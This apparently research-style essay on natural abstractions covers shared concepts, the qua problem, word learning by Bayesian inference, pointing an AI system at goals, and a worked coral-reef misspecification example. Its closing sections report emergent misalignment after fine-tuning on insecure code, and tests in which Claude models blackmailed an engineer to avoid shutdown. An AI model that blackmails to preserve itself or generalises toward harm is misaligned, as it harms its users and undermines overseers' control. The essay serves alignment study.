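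In another of the post's examples, the same division into four groups is best for every goal. For any number of groups from five to thirteen, no single division is best for every goal, but at fourteen one is again. The best divisions into more than four groups all subdivide the original four, so agents with more memory would share those four groups and differ in how they subdivide them. This example supports the shared-candidates reply much better than the prize machine does.

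The model leaves out space, time and the effort of reasoning, and it assumes that agents make the best use of whatever they store. We therefore can't use it to determine whether our environment is more like the first example or the second. But it shows that goals aren't the only possible reason for agents to use different levels.

### Are there few enough candidates?

The philosopher John Dupré believes that the world contains real kinds but denies that there is one correct way to sort things into them. He calls this view *promiscuous realism*, and one of his examples is the lily. Botanists used to include onions and garlic in the lily family because of similarities in their structure, but a florist wouldn't call an onion a lily. Dupré didn't think this showed that florists were wrong. There are many ways to sort plants by real similarities, these ways cut across one another, and the right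 one depends on what the sorting is for. (Botanists have since moved onions to another family.)

Biologists don't agree on a single definition of a species either. One definition depends on which organisms breed with one another, another on shared ancestry, and a third on ecological role. All three separate perch from pike, but they can classify some frogs differently. The edible frog of Europe is a hybrid of the pool frog and the marsh frog. It usually passes on only its marsh-frog genes, so it has to mate with pool frogs to produce more edible frogs. If a species must be able to breed independently of other species, edible frogs don't qualify, although they differ from both parent species in appearance and behaviour. Bdelloid rotifers, which are microscopic animals, reproduce without mating, so the breeding test can't be applied to them. They still fall into distinct clusters by shape and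 genes.

Three definitions are still a short list, and each suits a different question. Breeding affects how a new gene can spread, shared ancestry is a good guide to traits nobody has checked yet, and ways of life affect which animals compete for food. Dupré's view is compatible with a shared set of candidates if new purposes mostly reuse old groupings, but it becomes a serious problem if they keep adding new ones.

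Some concepts also don't belong to any one level. A parasite can be a stretch of DNA that copies itself within a genome, a louse on a carp or a cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest. Grouping these together is useful because each benefits at a host's expense, and hosts tend to evolve defences. But no choice of size would put them in the same category. A list of candidates therefore has to include patterns that recur at several levels as well as the levels themselves, which makes it longer.

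The main reason to think the list is short is how quickly people learn words. Wentworth and Lorell argue that because babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, they must have done nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before hearing it. There are about 10³⁰ ways to divide a hundred objects into those a word applies to and those it doesn't. A yes-or-no example gives at most one bit of information. Ten examples can therefore single out one meaning from at most 1,024, so a child who learns the word that quickly must already have ruled out almost all the other divisions.

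This is good evidence that the child considers few meanings, but weaker evidence that the environment is the reason. The child and the person who uses the word have similar brains, and Harwood argues that agents share concepts almost entirely because they are alike. Trained networks are a better test because they are less like us, although the evidence from them is mixed.

Steiner's worry that there are too many natural abstractions would remain even if most groupings were useless, since there might still be many similar useful ones. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. An abstraction is more natural if more of the algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently favour it, and if it is simpler to locate in efficient models of the world. On this view, AI systems would mostly use the most natural abstraction in any cluster of similar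 ones, so having many candidates would not be much of a problem.

The reply suggests such a ranking only tentatively, and it would solve the problem only if one abstraction were well ahead of the others. Someone would also have to decide which learning algorithms to count, and that choice could change the ranking. In the prize machine example, learners with room for four signals would put colour first, while learners with room for five would put the note first.

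### Weeds, poisons and furniture

Many everyday concepts seem to depend on what people want. A weed, for example, is roughly a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. Duckweed is a weed to a pond owner who wants to see the fish and a crop to a farmer who feeds it to ducks, so nobody could tell which it is by examining the plant alone.

But we can examine the gardener as well as the plant. Suppose half the gardeners in a town pull up all their mint and the other half leave it alone. We can't predict whether a plant will survive the week just from knowing that it is mint, but once we see what happens to one mint plant, we can predict what will happen to the others in the same garden. The gardener's attitude to mint is therefore a natural latent over what happens to the mint plants in that garden. Even an agent with no interest in gardening would need a concept of that attitude to predict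 what happens in the garden, just as player A needed a concept of the rim once B was on the board.

"Poison" depends less on people's wishes. Tap water with enough chlorine to keep it safe for people can kill goldfish, so whether the chlorine is a poison depends on the animal and the dose. Chemists with different wishes would still measure the same lethal dose. But poisons have little in common apart from their effects. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, while the toxin that causes botulism blocks signals from nerves to muscles. The general concept is good for deciding what to keep away from children, but a doctor needs to know the kind of poison a patient has swallowed to choose an antidote.

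"Furniture" is a harder case. The students in Rosch and colleagues' study agreed on only three attributes of furniture as a category, and a wardrobe has little in common with a stool. It's hard to see why an agent that never sits down or stores clothes would group them together. But people have built factories, shops and removal firms around the category, so an agent that wants to predict what a furniture shop sells will find the concept useful even if it never uses furniture itself.

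Wentworth has accepted this general point. An otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict things far away. The Jewish dietary laws are another example. They allow fish with both fins and scales, so perch and carp are kosher but eels and catfish are not. A biologist studying the pond would have little reason to sort fish this way, but someone who wants to know what a kosher fishmonger stocks almost has to.

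These examples change what the first premise can mean. The candidates may be independent of the learning agent's goals, but they depend partly on people's goals, because people are part of the environment and have rearranged much of it. This gives an AI system that has to deal with people a reason to learn many human concepts that would otherwise be unnatural. But the system may learn a concept to predict people without using it in its own decisions.

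Yudkowsky raises a related problem about concepts whose boundaries depend on how the mind using them works. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects less agreement with our concepts about possible actions, and much less with concepts about the AI's own internals. His example is "easy to understand", since what is easy for a person may not be easy for an AI, which might not even have a single notion of effort. Wentworth agrees that an AI wouldn't apply this concept to itself as people do, but he thinks it may need the human version to predict humans.

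Human values are a similar case. Wentworth has given a probability of at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is less sure that human values themselves are, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures.

### Can one agent follow another's choice?

An agent that has room for only some of the candidates may never learn the ones that another agent uses. Steiner suggests that neural networks may also miss abstractions because of the way they learn. Once a network has found one way to solve a problem, training does little to make it learn another, even if the other would be useful elsewhere.

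Sometimes the agent's capacity is too small. Harwood imagines a tarantula that has attended lectures on Bulgarian history and then been elected president of Bulgaria. It still wouldn't have a good concept of Bulgaria.

On the other side, Wentworth argues that some goals require an agent to prepare for many possible goals. If the players in a game don't find out how to win until late on, it makes sense for them to start by collecting resources, gathering information and building general-purpose tools, which are likely to help whatever the winning condition turns out to be. It also makes sense to learn many abstractions and become good at picking up new ones. Many real goals are like this, because the agent doesn't know in advance which smaller tasks they will involve.

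This is a good reason to expect that a capable agent can learn most candidates when it needs them, but a weaker reason to think it has already learned them. Harwood gives the example of honeybees, which dance to tell one another where to find nectar. People can understand the dance, but only because some people cared enough about bees to spend years studying them. Harwood doesn't think we should say that two agents "naturally converge" on a concept if one has to set out to learn what the other is using.

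Understanding another agent is also a somewhat different ability from finding patterns in the world. A researcher studying a pond knows what they are trying to predict, and can look for summaries that help. To work out what another agent means by an unfamiliar concept, the researcher may first have to guess what the agent is trying to do, and learn the simpler concepts it used to build this one. Somebody who had never heard of money would find it hard to understand "mortgage", however many mortgage documents they saw. Each step might be learnable, but a person with limited time might not get through all of them.

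### Used, learned or translated

Whether a shared set of candidates answers the objection depends on what people want to conclude from it. The strong conclusion is that two agents use the same concepts, the middle one is that they learn the same concepts, and the weak one is that each agent's concepts can be translated into the other's terms.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong: the same concepts in use | A short list of candidates fixed by the environment, agents that take their concepts from it, and enough similarity in goals, memory and circumstances for them to select the same ones |
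| Middle: the same concepts learned | The same short list, agents that take their concepts from it, and enough reason and capacity for each to learn nearly all of it |
| Weak: concepts that can be translated | Agreement about the relevant parts and predictions, a natural concept to translate, and an agent on the other side that has modelled the same parts or can learn to |

The strong conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises. Jenner and colleagues point out that agents could take all their concepts from one small set and still share few of them. If two agents each choose five concepts at random from the same 100 candidates, there is a 77% chance that they share none.

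Real agents don't choose at random, and many goals depend on the same things, such as money or energy. *Natural Abstraction* proves a modest result of this kind. Suppose an agent using one summary can bring about everything it could with another, perhaps after some outcomes are swapped for others. Then the first summary does at least as well on average over goals that treat those outcomes alike. This should increase the overlap, but a fish farmer and a water company can still be right to use different levels of description for the same lake. The original objection is correct about which concepts agents use, and Wentworth's reply to Harwood allows for this when the agents are narrow or not very capable.

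The middle conclusion is more plausible for some concepts than others. Even a fully general agent will have to learn some natural abstractions as it goes, because no agent could keep track of every object in the world. Wentworth expects advanced AI systems to have already learned the most widely relevant abstractions, which probably include most general facts about humans but not facts about particular people. So an AI might well already know what a pond is but still have to learn what the members of one angling club mean by a good day's fishing.

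Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem supports the weak conclusion. It requires Alice's latent to be natural, but not Bob's. Alice and Bob have to agree about the parts in question, but they can disagree about everything else they observe.

Translation therefore has a different requirement in each direction. People can be sure of finding one of their own concepts in a machine's model only if that concept is natural, so a concept like "furniture" may be a risk. For a machine's concept to be a function of ours, the machine's concept has to be natural, and one about the machine's own workings may be a risk.

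Bob must also have modelled the parts well enough. Suppose Alice runs the fish farm in region 7 and has a concept of that region's oxygen. If Bob has the full list of regional states, he can find hers in it. If he has only the state of the whole lake, he can guess region 7's state correctly 90% of the time, but the theorem doesn't apply, because the lake's state doesn't account for everything that the sensors in region 7 have in common. He would have to look at the lake again to learn the region's state.

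Even when the theorem applies, the translation may not be practical. Jenner and colleagues point out that information theory ignores how much computation a task takes. Some functions scramble a message quickly but are impractically slow to undo. The original is still a function of the scrambled message, which contains all the same information. If Bob's latent had this relation to Alice's, the theorem would guarantee that a translation exists, but Alice couldn't use it in practice. This is less of a worry if Bob relies on Alice's concept in his own reasoning, since he must then have some practical way to compute it.

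Size is another obstacle. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers an extreme failure of natural abstraction, in which a faithful translation of a human concept into an AI's internal language might be too long to fit in the AI.

But an agent doesn't always have to hold a whole concept to refer to it. Wentworth's example is the DNA of a species of tree. Before anyone could read DNA, people could tell that something must carry the information that made the trees so alike. They could talk about it and work out some of its properties, although nobody knew the sequence and no human could have memorized it. *Natural Abstraction* accepts this example but questions whether it covers every case, since some concepts might be so complicated that an agent couldn't store even a reference to them.

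## Directing a system at one concept among several levels

Even if a person and a machine have learned exactly the same concepts, the person still has to convey which concept a request is about. Pointing at an example can leave this unclear, because anyone who points at a perch is also pointing at a fish and an animal.

### One sample, many kinds

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also mean an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing again won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage.

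A learner that considers only natural abstractions might ignore such odd readings. Choosing the right level is harder, because "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" are all natural abstractions and a single dalmatian is an example of each.

The same difficulty arises for the causal theory of reference, which holds that a word gets its meaning through contact between the first speaker to use it and the thing named. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny made this difficulty widely known as the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic, 2024) gives the example of someone who introduces the word "mammal" by pointing at a cat. The problem is to explain why the word refers to mammals when the cat is also feline, soft and orange.

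Devitt and Sterelny answered that the speaker must also have some description in mind. Someone who intends to name an animal species has ruled out softness and orangeness, and contact with the cat determines which species the name refers to. But the causal theory was appealing partly because people can name things they know almost nothing about. A person could name the platypus while believing that it isn't a mammal, and the more description a theory requires, the harder it is to allow for such mistakes.

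In 2023 Max Deutsch argued that a word's reference can be fixed without a description, by the property that caused the speaker to use it. If Adam meets an elephant in a forest and names it, the word refers to elephants because the animal's being an elephant made him speak. Similarly, when hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the heat causes the break and the acidity is irrelevant. Papic replies that an event nearly always depends on several properties. The beaker also broke because its glass was thin, and nothing in the physics singles out one property as the cause.

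Nested levels strengthen this reply. If the animal hadn't been a mammal, it couldn't have been an elephant, and Adam wouldn't have spoken. Yablo's principle of proportionality, by which "red" is a better candidate than "scarlet" for the cause of the pigeon's pecking, might still single out one level, but it could easily be the wrong one. Adam would have said the same thing in response to a mammoth, so the proportional cause may be something like "huge animal with a trunk".

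### Guessing the level from examples

Children can't see a speaker's intentions, yet they learn words at several levels. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this with a rule they call the *size principle*. If a speaker picks examples at random from a concept with $|h|$ members, each member has a chance of $1/|h|$ of being picked. After $n$ examples $X$, the probability that the word means $h$ is therefore

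$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

for every concept that contains all the examples, and zero for the rest. $P(h)$ is the learner's *prior*, the probability they gave that meaning beforehand.

Suppose the learner's world contains 10 dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals, with each group including the one before. The learner expects new words to name things at the basic level, so "dog" has a prior of 0.9. A speaker then points at dalmatians and calls each one a "fep".

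| Meaning of "fep" | Members | Prior | After one dalmatian | After three dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Dog | 100 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Animal | 1,000 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

After one example, the three products are 0.05/10 = 0.005, 0.9/100 = 0.009 and 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and "dog" has 64% of the total. The next two dalmatians are consistent with all three meanings, but they change the learner's mind because getting three dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word applied to every dog.

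Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on 22 students, who helped a puppet find all the "feps" among 24 pictures. The results are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, described here using the animal examples. After seeing one dalmatian, students chose 76% of the other dogs and 9% of the other animals. After seeing three dalmatians, they chose only 16% of the other dogs. After seeing three different kinds of dog, they chose 91% of the other dogs, and after three different kinds of animal, they chose 87% of the other animals.

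Three- and four-year-olds behaved similarly. In one version, the experimenter either named a single toy three times or named three nearly identical toys once each. The children extended the word to the wider basic category 40% of the time with one toy and 6% with three. The number of toys must have made the difference, because the children heard the word three times in both cases.

The children had a weaker preference for the basic level than the students did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have picked up this preference from long experience of how people use words. If so, we can't rely on a machine to share it. A learner with no such preference, which gave the three meanings equal priors, would see a single dalmatian and assign a probability of 0.90 to "fep" meaning dalmatian. So two learners that consider the same meanings can draw different conclusions from the same example if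 their priors differ.

The size principle also depends on who chooses the examples. In another study that year, Xu and Tenenbaum had a teacher name one object and then either name two more like it or ask the learner to find two more, with a sticker as the prize for children. A learner who wants the sticker will pick the most similar objects available, whatever the word means. The similarity of the three examples is then not evidence for a narrower meaning, so "dog" stays at 0.64 in the calculation above. Adults and children both generalised more broadly when they had chosen the examples themselves.

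The study had only 14 adults and 24 children. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank repeated it five times and got a statistically significant result twice. Combining all the data, they estimated the effect at 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the original estimate. People seem to take account of who chose the examples, though less than the first results suggested.

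The narrowing from one example to three has held up better. A group led by John Spencer reported in 2011 that the effect reversed when the examples appeared one at a time, as they usually do in life. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran twelve experiments with 600 participants and found a large narrowing effect whether the examples appeared together or one at a time. The effect disappeared, or slightly reversed, when people did the three-example trials first. Those participants probably still remembered the three dalmatians when they later saw a single one. A teacher who wants to convey a concept at a particular level therefore has to know what the learner has already seen.

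### From words to goals

If a machine misunderstands a word, a person can correct it in conversation. Misunderstanding a goal may be more serious, and goals are harder to convey. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the observation that people mostly care about things they infer. For example, you infer from the light reaching your eyes that there is a tree, or that a friend is happy. A person's goals are therefore about latents in that person's model of the world. Yet people want their friends to actually be happy, not just to look happy.

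The problem is to find what these latents correspond to in the world, or in another agent's model, and to express that in a form an AI system can pursue. Some latents correspond to nothing. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts for a machine to make happy. Wentworth thinks "tree" is different, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. Natural latents help here because they give conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another.

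Wentworth describes a machine that tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves, usually in a picture of a news report, but they miss the killing in the other worlds. The machine therefore infers that people want genocides kept out of the news.

The system could ask people to rank its actions, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world. Premodern people, for instance, had no way to think about genetic engineering. Watching how people behave doesn't show everything they care about either. Someone can care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, and nothing they do would reveal it.

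These failures could happen even if every human concept had a single counterpart in the machine's model. When the model has several levels, a person's concept may have several plausible counterparts, each of which could be a natural latent over its own set of parts.

### What a shared list saves

A shared set of candidates greatly reduces the information needed to specify a concept. Suppose a person and a machine have the same numbered list of a million concepts. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, the person can identify any of them with a 20-bit message. If the context has narrowed the choice to eight levels of one thing, 3 bits are enough. Without such a list, it can take 100 bits to specify which of a hundred objects a concept covers, and that still doesn't determine whether it covers the next object.

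The short message works only if the person and the machine number the levels the same way. If the machine lists the eight levels in a different order, the person's number 5 may be the machine's number 2. There are 40,320 possible orders, so identifying the right one can take 15.3 bits, about five times as many as the message itself. For a million concepts in an arbitrary order, it would take about 18.5 million bits. That would fit in a 2.3-megabyte file, but someone would still have to work out which concept each of the machine's numbers refers to.

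Someone who cares about only one concept needs to find only one entry in the key, which takes 20 bits of evidence, or 3 bits if only the level is in doubt. Examples can supply this evidence. In the dalmatian case, each example gives log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits in favour of "dalmatian" over "dog". The prior gives 4.2 bits in favour of "dog", so "dalmatian" becomes more probable after the second example.

Numbering nested levels from fine to coarse is an unreliable way to specify one, because if the machine has one extra level near the bottom, everything above it moves up by one. Features in a network don't have stable numbers either, since they split as the dictionary of features grows. Words are probably the best shared index available, and a language model has learned from human text which of its concepts goes with "dog". But people use many words for more than one level. "The reef" can mean the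 coral, the animals that live on it, or the whole system.

### Setting the goal directly

Another approach is to write the goal into the network without using examples. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that a network has an internal concept of whatever people want to aim it at, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the network has a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to achieve any goal it receives. Researchers would use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, to locate the concept and the search process, then make the concept the goal of the search.

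If both assumptions hold, this removes the risk that training gives a system a different goal from the one its designers chose, but they still have to choose the goal. Wentworth expects that specifying it would be more like writing a description in the network's internal language than picking a concept from a list. Researchers would probably also have to repeat the operation during training, before a half-formed search settled on something else. Wentworth wouldn't rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

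*The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that a network's concepts for the things people care about may be very fuzzy. This is particularly risky when a concept could refer to several levels. If a network's concept of a healthy reef covers the coral, the species and the ecosystem without distinguishing them, making that concept the goal does not determine which of the three the goal refers to.

Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mainly disagreed about whether trained systems contain such a search. One critic argued that no system could examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. A realistic system might compare ten plans or a million, so most of its ability would lie in the shortcuts that generate good plans to compare, and those shortcuts might suit only the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many rules for recognising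 winning positions. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, most of those rules would be useless.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide even if the exit moves. People can also take on very different tasks, such as finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice or posting books abroad in time for Christmas. The first critic eventually accepted that a trained system could work this way but still expected most systems to be more specialised.

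How well a trained system can be redirected may depend on the level of the new goal. A machine trained to increase the number of corals on a reef will have good shortcuts for growing coral. If researchers redirect it towards the reef's whole ecosystem, it may keep proposing to plant coral, because it finds those plans easily.

### A reef that improves in every example

Suppose a government asks a machine to protect a coral reef. The government might mean the number of coral colonies, the survival of the reef's species, or the functioning of its ecosystem, which feeds fish and shelters the coast from waves. Each is measured by an index set to zero today. The table gives invented figures for how many points each index gains or loses per unit of money spent.

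| Spending | Coral colonies | Species survival | Ecosystem function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner water (first 10 units only) | +5 | +4 | +4 |
| Planting one fast-growing coral | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Breeding rare species in aquariums | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Concrete wave barriers and grazing fish | −1 | 0 | +2 |

The machine learns from past projects that the managers considered successful, all with budgets of ten units or less. Cleaner water is the best use of such a budget for all three goals, so every project looks the same whichever goal the managers had, and all three indexes rise together. The machine could not learn which index matters from even a thousand such examples.

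Now the machine gets a budget of 100 units. The first ten go to cleaner water, and the other ninety go to whatever raises the machine's target fastest.

| The machine's target | Coral colonies | Species survival | Ecosystem function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral colonies | 320 | −50 | −50 |
| Species survival | 50 | 310 | 40 |
| Ecosystem function | −40 | 40 | 220 |

Suppose the managers wanted a working ecosystem but the machine learned coral count as its goal. The mistake makes no difference up to a budget of ten units, but past 50 units the result is worse than doing nothing. The machine may understand all three goals perfectly well, in which case teaching it more about reefs wouldn't help.

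Strong optimisation doesn't always lead to different plans for different goals. If more money could always improve the water, the same plan would be best for all three goals at any budget. The best plans differ when the machine runs out of actions that serve all three goals and still has the means to do more. More capable systems will probably reach that point more often, because they can find extreme actions that nobody tried in the past.

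A machine with all three concepts can work out where they disagree. It could then ask the managers how they would spend the eleventh unit, and their answer would show which goal they have. But the managers have to understand what they are choosing. If they judge plans by aerial photographs, then "looks healthy from above" fits the past examples as well as the other three goals do. A reef covered in one fast-growing coral may look healthy from the air, so the machine could make the same mistake as the one in Wentworth's picture-ranking example.

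### Goals that span levels

The managers may well care about more than one level. They might want the parrotfish species to survive, the reef to keep sheltering the village, and an old turtle that every diver recognizes to stay unharmed. These goals can conflict. For example, conservation workers kill crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, to protect reefs. Someone who cared only about the welfare of individual animals probably wouldn't do that.

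The length of the message is still no obstacle. Selecting any combination of eight levels takes 8 bits, and giving each level one of sixteen possible weights takes 32. It is much harder to know what the weights should be, such as how many points of coral are worth giving up to save one species. The managers may never have had to make that trade-off, because everything improved at once in all their past projects.

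A cautious machine could maximize the lowest of the three indexes. After cleaning the water, it would spend about 26 units on planting coral, 26 on aquariums and 38 on barriers and grazing fish, which brings every index to about 90. Managers who cared only about the ecosystem would get 90 instead of a possible 220, but they would avoid the −50 they would get from a machine that counts corals. The machine protects only what has an index, so it would give the turtle no weight. Changing the units of one index would also change the plan.

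Designers could instead aim the machine at what its users intend, which Wentworth guesses is easier to express in a network's internal language than "human values". The users would then choose the level. But their intentions can also be read at several levels. Suppose the managers ask for more coral because they believe it will protect the village. The machine could plant coral, protect the village by other means, or do what the managers would want if they understood reefs better. It would still need a way to choose among these.

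### How broadly training generalises

Developers mostly shape a system's behaviour by training it on examples, so it matters which level of concept the network learns from them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

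Xu and Tenenbaum's learner would have drawn a much narrower lesson, because 6,000 examples picked at random from all kinds of bad behaviour would almost certainly not all be insecure code. But this kind of training rewards the model for giving certain responses to certain prompts, without treating the examples as a sample from a concept. A model that behaves badly everywhere can give those responses as well as one that only writes insecure code. Similarly, additional examples didn't favour the narrower meaning when the children picked them themselves. The training result therefore depends on which solution is easiest for the network to learn.

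Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied this in follow-up work with models trained on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave generally, a solution that fitted the examples with a smaller change to the network and was more stable. The penalty works rather like a negative example. A child who sees one dalmatian called a "fep" and then learns that a Labrador isn't one can rule out both "dog" and "animal" as the meaning.

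When the users in Betley and colleagues' training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model misbehave elsewhere. The code was identical, so the stated reason must have changed what the model learned.

Training for good behaviour can instead generalise too narrowly. One test in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where, for instance, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training them to advise users facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model itself faced no dilemma in those examples. Training on documents about the principles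 Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on responses that only showed good behaviour reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. It also reports that three million tokens of the advice data (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that imitated the test.

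The reasoning may help by showing which level is meant. A refusal to blackmail an engineer is an example of passing this test, of not blackmailing people and of acting ethically. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits acting ethically much better than the other two. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a similar cue, when a parent says "This is a Dalmatian. It's a kind of dog." The advice data may work for another reason, because it varies the situation while keeping the principle the same, much as hearing a word used for three kinds of dog suggests that it means "dog".

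Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, whereas the earlier Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. But the test covers only one kind of dilemma, and the older models trained directly on similar cases also improved on it without doing better in the separate audits. A perfect score on its own is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

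It isn't clear why training on bad code changes a model broadly while training on good conduct changes it narrowly. Perhaps training makes whichever change is easiest. A model that already behaves well almost everywhere may need only a small adjustment to pass one more test, while a model that has to produce thousands of harmful answers may find it easiest to become harmful in general. In either case, performance on the training examples wouldn't show how broad the change was. Kutasov and colleagues could tell only because they also ran audits unlike the training cases. The equivalent for the reef would be a trial with a budget of more than ten units.
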